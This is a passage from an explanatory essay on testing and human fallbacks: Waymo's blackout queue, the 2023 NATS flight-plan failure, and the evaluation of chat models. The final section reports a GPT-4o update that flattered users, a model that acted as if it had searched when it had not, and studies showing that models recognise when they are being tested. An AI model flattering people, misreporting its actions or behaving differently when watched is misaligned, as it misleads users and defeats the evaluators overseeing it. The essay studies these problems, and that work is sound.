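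Waymo's experience on freeways suggests that a fix may fail even for a situation its cars have already met. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them. In November, three robotaxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, without a collision or injury, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an imminent hazard there. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the earlier ones.

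A heavy tail does not by itself make a car dangerous, because most surprises do no harm if the car slows down or gets help. Waymo's injury record would otherwise be hard to explain. Koopman says the question was always whether engineers could catch enough rare cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable. In practice, companies have stopped trying to catch them all and rely on deferral (defined in the first section), in which the car can contact people in remote offices when its software is unsure.

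Deferring to a person works only if the software detects that it needs help, which is hard because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The person then has to understand a scene they have only just begun to watch, and have the time and means to act. The person may also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

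### The evening of 20 December 2025

Two days after Strigini's reply to Jones, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the blackout tested deferral on a large scale.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver stops and takes a turn. If the software was unsure, the car sent a request to a remote assistance agent and waited until the agent had looked at the scene and confirmed that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting to deploy its cars, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

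The first traffic lights failed at about noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point that day, and that for several hours they had no notable trouble with the dark lights. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to human agents rose far above normal. The agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which made the congestion worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots. The service resumed in most areas the next day.

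The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that some of these were in ordinary traffic jams, so the figure does not measure failures at dark lights. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on without a person at the wheel. Staff or tow trucks had to collect the rest, 62 by the company's count, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

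*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 pm to have that car moved was still on hold ten minutes later. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its records were incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

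Waymo's second fallback was a telephone hotline for police and firefighters. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that had delayed the agents. The power cut had also reached some of the company's own buildings. This was a common-mode failure, because the blackout stopped the cars and also overloaded both groups of people who were supposed to get them moving.

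An emergency in June 2025 had been a warning. Dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo. He texted the company again in December, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm he told its chief executive about the car blocking the fire crew. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

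Stopping when the software can't resolve a situation is often safe for a driverless car's passengers, but a car stopped in an intersection can still do harm if it blocks an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopping condition should set a minimum standard, and that simply pausing in a lane of traffic might not meet it.

### Ten reviewers and 400 cars

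Reviewers who normally have time to spare can be overwhelmed within minutes, as a short calculation shows. All the numbers are assumptions, because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose ten reviewers serve 400 cars and spend half a minute on each request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every 40 minutes, and different cars send them for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a burst water main. The reviewers get ten requests a minute, half of what they can handle. According to Erlang's formula, devised for telephone exchanges, about 4 per cent of requests have to wait, and those wait about six seconds on average.

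Coincidence alone will hardly ever overload the reviewers. They can expect an average of 100 requests in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 10. Their limit of 200 is ten standard deviations above that average.

Now the power fails, and all 400 cars send a request in the same minute. The reviewers need 20 minutes to answer them, so the average car waits about ten. But the cars that get an answer soon reach another dark light and send another request, and the queue never empties. Say that a car drives for four minutes between requests and then stands for *T* minutes, including the half-minute of review. Each car sends a request every 4 + *T* minutes. Once the queue has settled, the requests match what the reviewers can answer:

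400 / (4 + *T*) = 20

This gives *T* = 16. Each car drives for 4 minutes and then stands still for 16, so 320 of the 400 cars are stopped at any moment. The reviewers work as fast as they did the day before, and every answer they give may be correct.

Doubling the staff to 20 reviewers reduces the wait to six minutes but still leaves 240 cars stopped. The company would need about 45 reviewers to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Withdrawing cars is cheaper. If only 80 stay on the road, they send about 18 requests a minute, which the original ten reviewers can just about handle. But the company has to withdraw cars early, because a car already stuck in an intersection can't easily leave the road.

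The real queue could be worse than this one. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request may not help until someone has moved the car in front. Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first, which could make the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

In this example, it matters whether the requests are independent. Human drivers react to a dark traffic light in different ways, and most of them manage to get through. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's point that computer drivers all react the same way, so one event can produce the same failure across a whole fleet. Even if 98 per cent of 1,000 cars handle a dark light correctly, 20 will be in trouble at the same time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout appeared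 to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### What Waymo disclosed and changed

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled. At a state hearing on 9 January 2026, its lawyer cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later Waymo released the number of stops, but not their locations or durations, which the city says it needs for emergency planning.

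In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, close to the ratio in the example above. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a letter in which Waymo put the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds" and said that the software resolves most of its questions before the agent replies. That average is reassuring for ordinary days, but it doesn't show how long the wait would be in a blackout, when requests arrive together and the cars at dark lights have to stay where they are until someone answers.

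Waymo made two main changes. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner than they did in December. The company can also mark an area as blacked out and tell its cars. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, says that cars that meet dark lights in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the queue example, this is equivalent to making *T* zero for most cars, and it would require no extra reviewers.

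Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. San Francisco asked the state to make companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and test those plans in joint exercises. Koopman suggests a full rehearsal in the streets, like those American airports must hold every three years, because it can reveal a wrong assumption that nobody thought to question.

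A California law that was due to take effect on 1 July 2026 requires a person to answer the hotline for emergency crews within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute call, though crews may still have to wait for someone to move the car. On 4 July, Waymo cars added to the traffic jams around the city's fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor again raised the matter with the state. The blackout setting would not have helped, because the traffic lights did not cause the problem.

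Letting the cars decide alone removes the human check in the conditions that made Waymo introduce it. Any mistakes the agents were catching would go uncorrected, and an error in the new rule would affect every car in the area. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often an agent's answer changed what the car would have done. If agents overruled the software once in 100,000 dark lights, the checks probably did more harm by blocking traffic than they prevented. If they overruled it once in 100, the cars alone would make about 70 decisions in 7,000 crossings that an agent would have stopped. Senator Markey asked Waymo how often human input altered a car's driving plan, and the company withheld the figure as a trade secret. The other six companies he questioned also refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

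## The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, one flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls civilian aircraft flying over the United Kingdom. The airline had filled in the plan correctly, NATS staff were at work, and there was no power failure like the one that disrupted San Francisco's robotaxis. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without a failure of this kind.

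An independent panel wrote the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), and NATS published its own investigation. The two accounts agree closely on what happened, but not on whether testers should have found the fault beforehand.

### Two places called DVL

Airlines have to file a flight plan before flying through controlled airspace. The plan describes the route as a series of *waypoints* (named positions on the map) and airways (named routes between them). In Europe the plan goes first to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol's computers add waypoints that the airline left out and send the plan to the countries that need it. The NATS system then finds the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers.

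The plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It reached NATS at 8:32 am, four hours before the aircraft was due in UK airspace. It contained the route twice, once as the airline had written it and once as Eurocontrol's longer list of points. The software used the longer list to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It then had to find those two points in the airline's version to extract the part between them.

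The airline's flight plan listed the entry point, APSOV, but not the exit point, SITET, because the airline had given only the name of the airway for that stretch, as the rules allow. When an exit point was missing, the software tried the waypoints beyond it, one after another, until it found one that the airline had listed.

| Waypoint tried as the exit | In the airline's version? |
|---|---|
| SITET | No |
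| ETRAT | No |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | Yes, but there it meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota |
| LGL (northern France) | Yes, but the software never got this far |

Deauville and Devil's Lake are about 4,000 nautical miles apart and have the same code. The Civil Aviation Authority panel estimates that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint. International standards keep such waypoints far apart, which helps pilots but not a program that compares only the letters. The software had an exit point that the aircraft would pass nearly six hours before its entry point. If it had ignored Devil's Lake and gone one step further, it would have reached LGL, which it could have used.

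Because the exit came before the entry, there was no UK stretch to extract. The software raised a *critical exception*, an error that meant it could not continue, and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive false data. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same search and disconnected itself too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

### Whether testing should have found the fault

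NATS argues that this plan would have been extremely difficult to predict, because the failure required six conditions at once. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, both outside UK airspace, one before the flight entered it and one after it left. The second waypoint had to be close to the exit point. The airline's version of the route had to include the first waypoint but omit both the second waypoint and the exit point. Before the software version in use that day went into service, testers ran more than 400,000 plans through it, including some with other arrangements of duplicate codes, but none met all six conditions.

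Even this many tests establish little under the 3/*n* rule. NATS was handling about three million plans a year, so 400,000 is seven weeks of traffic. If none of them causes a shutdown, the upper limit on the failure rate is one shutdown in about 133,000 plans, or one every 16 days. The 15 million plans processed in service lower the limit only to one in 5 million, or one shutdown every 20 months. Even that is too optimistic, because the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote much of the software in 2021, and under Littlewood's cautious rule the count starts again after a change. NATS is therefore probably right that a sample of ordinary traffic would have missed the fault.

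NATS had given the supplier a guide to extracting the UK part of a route, and it covered duplicate waypoints. The programming turned out to be more complex than the supplier expected, and its programmers left out the step that would have made the software ignore duplicates before the entry point. The Civil Aviation Authority panel expected the supplier to test whether the code matched the design, and NATS to confirm this in its acceptance tests. A tester working from the guide could have exposed the omission with one invented plan that required the missing step, without waiting for a strange plan to turn up among millions.

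NATS explains that the tests concentrated on the final output because the detailed steps in its guide never became separate formal requirements. It also says that it was not responsible for checking the supplier's code. The panel thought this reasonable, but wanted NATS to review how it checks that its suppliers test enough. The panel has the better case on the main question, since the designers had allowed for duplicate codes and the plan was therefore not strictly an unexpected scenario.

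Testing with random inputs, as Donaldson did, might also have found the fault. A program could have generated routes with many duplicate codes and missing exits. The testers would not have needed to know the right answer for each route, because any plan that shut the system down would have revealed a fault.

In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 software and gave it the French Bee plan. It made the same mistaken search, but a separate check flagged the result as invalid, so the software sent the plan to staff for manual handling and carried on with the next one. The supplier had dropped this check in the 2021 rewrite, and NATS had never known it existed. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates NATS, had audited neither version, because it thought the changes were unlikely to create significant safety risks.

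### A backup with the same fault

The main and backup systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults and broken connections. The chance of losing both systems is

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed)

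A disk failure in one room barely raises the chance of a disk failure in the other, so the second factor is small. But if a flight plan triggers a software fault, an identical program that receives the same plan will fail too. In this kind of common-mode failure, the second factor is 1 and the backup adds no protection.

One remedy is *software diversity*, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

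Most of the programs were good, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 125 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, but several had mishandled the same special cases. This fits Littlewood and Rushby's point that some demands are harder than others for everyone.

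The experiment's counts can also be used to calculate how much a second program would help as a backup. The figures below are averages over all 27 programs or over all possible pairs. A pair fails only if both programs fail.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | about 700 |
| Two copies of one program | about 700 |
| Two different programs, as measured | about 13 |
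| Two different programs, if failures were independent | about 0.4 |

In this experiment, two different programs failed together about 35 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, using two different programs made failure about 50 times less likely than using one. The results might differ for programs written by professionals.

NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to diverse software is the cost of developing a second program, connecting it and assuring its safety. It uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any air traffic body that uses it for flight plans. A second team might have avoided this fault, since the guide was right and the error was in the coding. But a step that one team found unexpectedly complex is also a likely place for another team to make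 a mistake. The 2018 software is some evidence for diversity, because it came from the same supplier and lacked the same step, but still worked.

A simpler safeguard would have been to keep the backup system from receiving a flight plan that had just stopped the main one. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the supplier agreed in hindsight that the design should have done this.

### The plan that kept coming back

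Restarting the system did not help. A separate message switch queued incoming plans and removed each one only when the processing system acknowledged it. The system had shut down before it could acknowledge the French Bee plan, so each time engineers reconnected it, the switch sent the plan again and the system shut down again.

The engineers had set the switch to hold back data, but this affected only new messages. The French Bee plan was already in another queue, which sent its contents automatically whenever there was a connection. The staff believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complex faults. At 12:39 pm they called the supplier, which had built both the switch and the processing system. Within about 20 minutes, its engineers had seen from the logs that the same message kept arriving, and had the waiting messages moved to a separate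 queue. Tests and repairs followed, with some delay because a server could not verify an engineer's correct password. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 pm.

They moved the plan aside before anyone knew what was wrong with it. Setting an input aside does not require understanding the fault, so it is a useful defence against situations designers did not foresee. Programmers call an input that stops every system that receives it a "poison message". A common protection is to move a message to a separate queue after a fixed number of failed attempts, but the NATS system had no such rule.

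NATS and the supplier gave the Civil Aviation Authority panel several reasons why the software stopped instead of setting the plan aside. Later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a plan can corrupt the updates that follow. The error also stopped the software before it finished the checks that would have released the plan for manual handling. Finally, the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many, so NATS considered it safest to stop and alert an engineer.

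The panel still thought that the system should have quarantined the plan. The discovery about the 2018 software made its case much stronger, because that version had done what NATS described as impossible. A quarantined plan also wouldn't have been lost, since staff already corrected by hand the few plans that the software rejected in normal use and could have entered this one. A simple counter could address the worry about many bad plans by letting the system set aside up to five an hour, for example, and shutting it down at the sixth.

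### Sixty plans an hour

With both systems down, staff at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire typed in flight data by hand. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the software processed 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They had seven terminals, but the plans came out on a single printer, in a format they had to translate as they typed. NATS had more terminals at Prestwick in Scotland, but staff there had training only for minor changes.

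At that rate, staff could type in 360 plans in six hours. Once the software was working again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes.

The system that supplies controllers with flight data always holds the next four hours of plans, which gave NATS some time. These plans become less accurate as aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times, so staff prioritised updating the records of aircraft already in the air. NATS also cut traffic to what its staff could handle, allowing 360 flights an hour from 11 am, 60 from 12:30 pm and 30 from 1 pm. It exempted 365 individual flights that it judged it could handle safely. It could not hold back long-haul flights that had already taken off. Of the 7,536 flights expected that day, 5,592 (74 per cent) operated.

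The failure led to no reported safety incidents. The human fallback protected aircraft, which the Civil Aviation Authority panel called a significant achievement by the staff. But the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million.

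Those totals leave out harm that is hard to price. The panel heard from a disabled woman whose airline repeatedly refused her the wheelchair she had booked for her flight home from Portugal. She reached Britain in considerable pain and had still not fully recovered several months later. Shutting down was safe for the aircraft, but, as NATS acknowledges, it moved some of the risk to people on the ground.

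Poor information made the loss larger. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports at 11:47 am, more than three hours after the shutdown, and some smaller airports learned of the problem from the news. Airlines cancelled flights without knowing how long the restrictions would last. NATS lifted the last of them at 6:03 pm, but airlines had already cancelled so many flights that at 8:30 pm Gatwick was expecting only four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

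### The price of people on standby

The panel asked whether NATS should have more people ready to enter plans by hand. NATS estimated that reaching 80 per cent of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million a year. If these staff could prevent the whole cost of a failure like this one, they would pay for themselves as long as one happened at least every seven to nine years. The system had failed after five years, so cost alone does not decide whether to hire them.

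The staff would probably prevent much less than the whole cost. NATS says manual processing is a way to keep flying safe and was never meant to maintain normal traffic. It told the Civil Aviation Authority panel that manual entry on that scale would bring more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. Airlines also change more plans during a disruption, so the work grows when the staff are already struggling to keep up. Like the extra reviewers in the robotaxi example, the staff would have very little to do on ordinary days and would be useful only for this kind of failure. Once the supplier had repaired the fault, the next such failure might also be much more than five years away. The panel accepted that the expense was not justified on safety or cost grounds, and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving.

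The engineer on call was at home for the holiday and, after remote repairs failed, took about an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. Keeping such engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel thought there was a case for doing this in summer and at other busy times. NATS calculated that with the engineer on site from the start, a solution would still probably not have come until 11:23 am, too late to avoid announcing restrictions at 10:45 am.

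Calling the supplier earlier would have taken almost no effort. NATS staff followed a procedure that went through one level of expertise after another, so they did not call for more than four hours. The system was running again an hour and 48 minutes after they did. If they had called at 9:30 am and the work had taken as long, it would have been back at about 11:20, before NATS cut traffic to 60 flights an hour. The diagnosis might have been slower, because NATS engineers would not yet have ruled out as many causes for the supplier. Even so, NATS concluded that earlier contact would most likely have shortened the failure, and recommended time limits or other triggers for calling the supplier.

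### Repairs and a new failure

NATS immediately added filters to the message switch to catch any plan with the same features. On the night of 18 September 2023 it installed a permanent repair, which stops the software from looking for an exit before the entry point. This removes the known fault, but another plan might trigger a different one. The Civil Aviation Authority said in 2024 that it would work with NATS to ensure that the system keeps running when errors occur that nobody has specified.

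The panel made 34 recommendations. By April 2025 NATS considered all those addressed to it complete, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). In December 2025 the Authority counted 32 of the 34 as complete or built into normal practice and planning, including those on software testing and diversity. The recommendation on diversity required NATS to review and explain its policy, but not to write a second program. The Authority wanted more evidence before closing the recommendation on contingency arrangements, which bears most directly on the human fallback. In March 2026 the minister reported that two recommendations were still open, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the minister's letter, *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026).

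On 8 September 2026 a NATS flight data system failed again. NATS (2026) attributed the failure to a software issue unrelated to the one in 2023 and promised a full report within 60 days. MercoPress' *UK air traffic control failure leaves close to a thousand flights canceled* (2026) reports that NATS applied a fix about three hours after announcing the problem. NATS first announced at 7:34 pm that it was operating normally, according to The Standard's *Air traffic control issue disrupts flights at major UK airports* (2026).

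NATS handled 6,094 of about 8,000 expected flights that day, or 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in 2023. The comparison is rough, since the faults were different and occurred at different times of day. Neal McMahon, Ryanair's chief operating officer, argued that NATS had not applied the lessons it promised after 2023. If the new fault was unrelated, the 2023 repair could not have prevented it. A fallback that kept more aircraft flying could have reduced the disruption, whatever the cause.

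## Chat models that pass their tests and misbehave in use

A chat model can fail while still answering every question, unlike the NATS system, which shut down in plain view of staff when it received a plan it could not handle. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

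### What the GPT-4o tests measured

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's pre-release checks. Automated tests cover mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mainly cover direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result can stop a release. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talk to the model. Finally, a small number of users get the new version in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions, for example in their thumbs-up ratings.

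The April update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

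More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Developers train chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which they score the model's answers and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so the bias that made the model worse probably also improved its test result, which is close to a common-mode failure. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing why they approved of the answers.

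The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI had no rule for how much their impressions should count. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software blogger, had found the company's first statement thin but compared its second to a good report on a service outage.

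Testers who can block a release because it feels wrong will sometimes delay a good one. When the product already has a working version, a delay seems minor compared with sending a bad update to 500 million people. But the promise to let testers block releases will be harder to keep after they have objected to five harmless updates in a row.

### A thousand prompts and a billion answers

Sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. Tests can miss rarer behaviour because they are small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test set typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts (the texts that users send), while chat services answer billions a day.

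Suppose that once in a million answers, on average, a model gets stuck and repeats one sentence until it reaches its length limit. If testers try 1,000 prompts, the chance that they see this at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

Out of 1,000 teams running such a test, 999 would see nothing wrong. Yet a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 1,000 stuck ones. Testers would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a stuck answer. By the 3/*n* rule, a test of 1,000 prompts with no stuck answers is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3 million stuck answers a day.

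A stuck answer does little harm, because the user can ask again. But to rule out a behaviour that should not happen even once a day, a simple pass-or-fail test would need about as many prompts as the service receives in a day.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, looked for a way to learn more from a small test. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a good answer in a test may still get a bad one once in 5,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times. If the bad answer is a particular string of words, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives each word. A test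 of 1,000 prompts then yields 1,000 probabilities, even if every answer was good.

Most prompts will hardly ever make a model repeat itself, but a request for 500 rhyming words might do so fairly often. The more prompts a service receives, the more likely the worst of them is to cause repetition. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of repetition that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Testers with 1,000 prompts can measure *Q*(100) directly and roughly estimate *Q*(1,000), but they need *Q*(1,000,000) for a service that receives a million prompts.

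To get there, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which hydrologists estimate rare floods from short records. It suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow a regular pattern. For elicitation probabilities the pattern is

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor. On a suitable logarithmic scale this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the factor is two thirds.

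| Rarity of the prompt | −ln *Q* | Chance of a stuck answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (from the test) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 15 |

Even if the testers have never seen a stuck answer, they can forecast that the worst of a million prompts will produce one about once in every 15 tries.

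Low probabilities can also add up without any bad prompt. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stuck answer, the service will produce ten on average, and the chance of it producing none is about 1 in 22,000.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, which is close enough that it can help a developer decide which behaviours to work on first. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence.

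Unlike the reliability growth models that Butler and Finelli tried, the method doesn't require developers to find a failure first, but it too assumes that a straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and checking the forecast would require generating a billion answers. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance. OpenAI could not have used the method to predict sycophancy in April 2025, because none of its release tests measured it.

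Later work tries to estimate the risk of rare failures with fewer samples and less error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards the bad behaviour so that examples turn up sooner, then adjusts the estimated risk to account for the steering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model itself to make forecasts of its rare failures more accurate.

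Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. To estimate how often a model gives an extremely long answer, for example, one could find the length that one answer in ten exceeds, generate more prompts like the ones that produced those answers, and repeat with a greater length. If one answer in ten passes each step, six steps reach a probability of (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, with far fewer than a million prompts. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 trials. However, they used a program to generate the prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

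### When real use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, since people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it.

An obvious remedy is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated grader counts how many answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same grader to real traffic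 and compare the results with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible, they were right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecast was better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and was no better on average. It did better on the rates that changed, which matter most for a decision about release.

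Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in forecasting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

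Real use also changes after the test. The rate of a misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in service than it changed between one model and the next. Changes in users' behaviour may explain only part of this variation, because OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those months. Whatever the cause, a rate that was correct on the day of release may soon be out of date.

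A company that builds a product on someone else's model has less control. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that the supplier may release a new version of the model, which may change the product's behaviour even if its code stays the same. Zhou recommends continuous monitoring and *regression tests*, which repeat a fixed set of checks after each change.

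Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked.

### Models that recognise a test

A chat model can respond to signs that it is being tested, unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. If those signs change the model's behavior, the test result doesn't apply to real use.

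Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as a prompt that looked like an exam question. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at rates close to those for real ones.

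*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a similar task with a broader mix of records. It mainly measures how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

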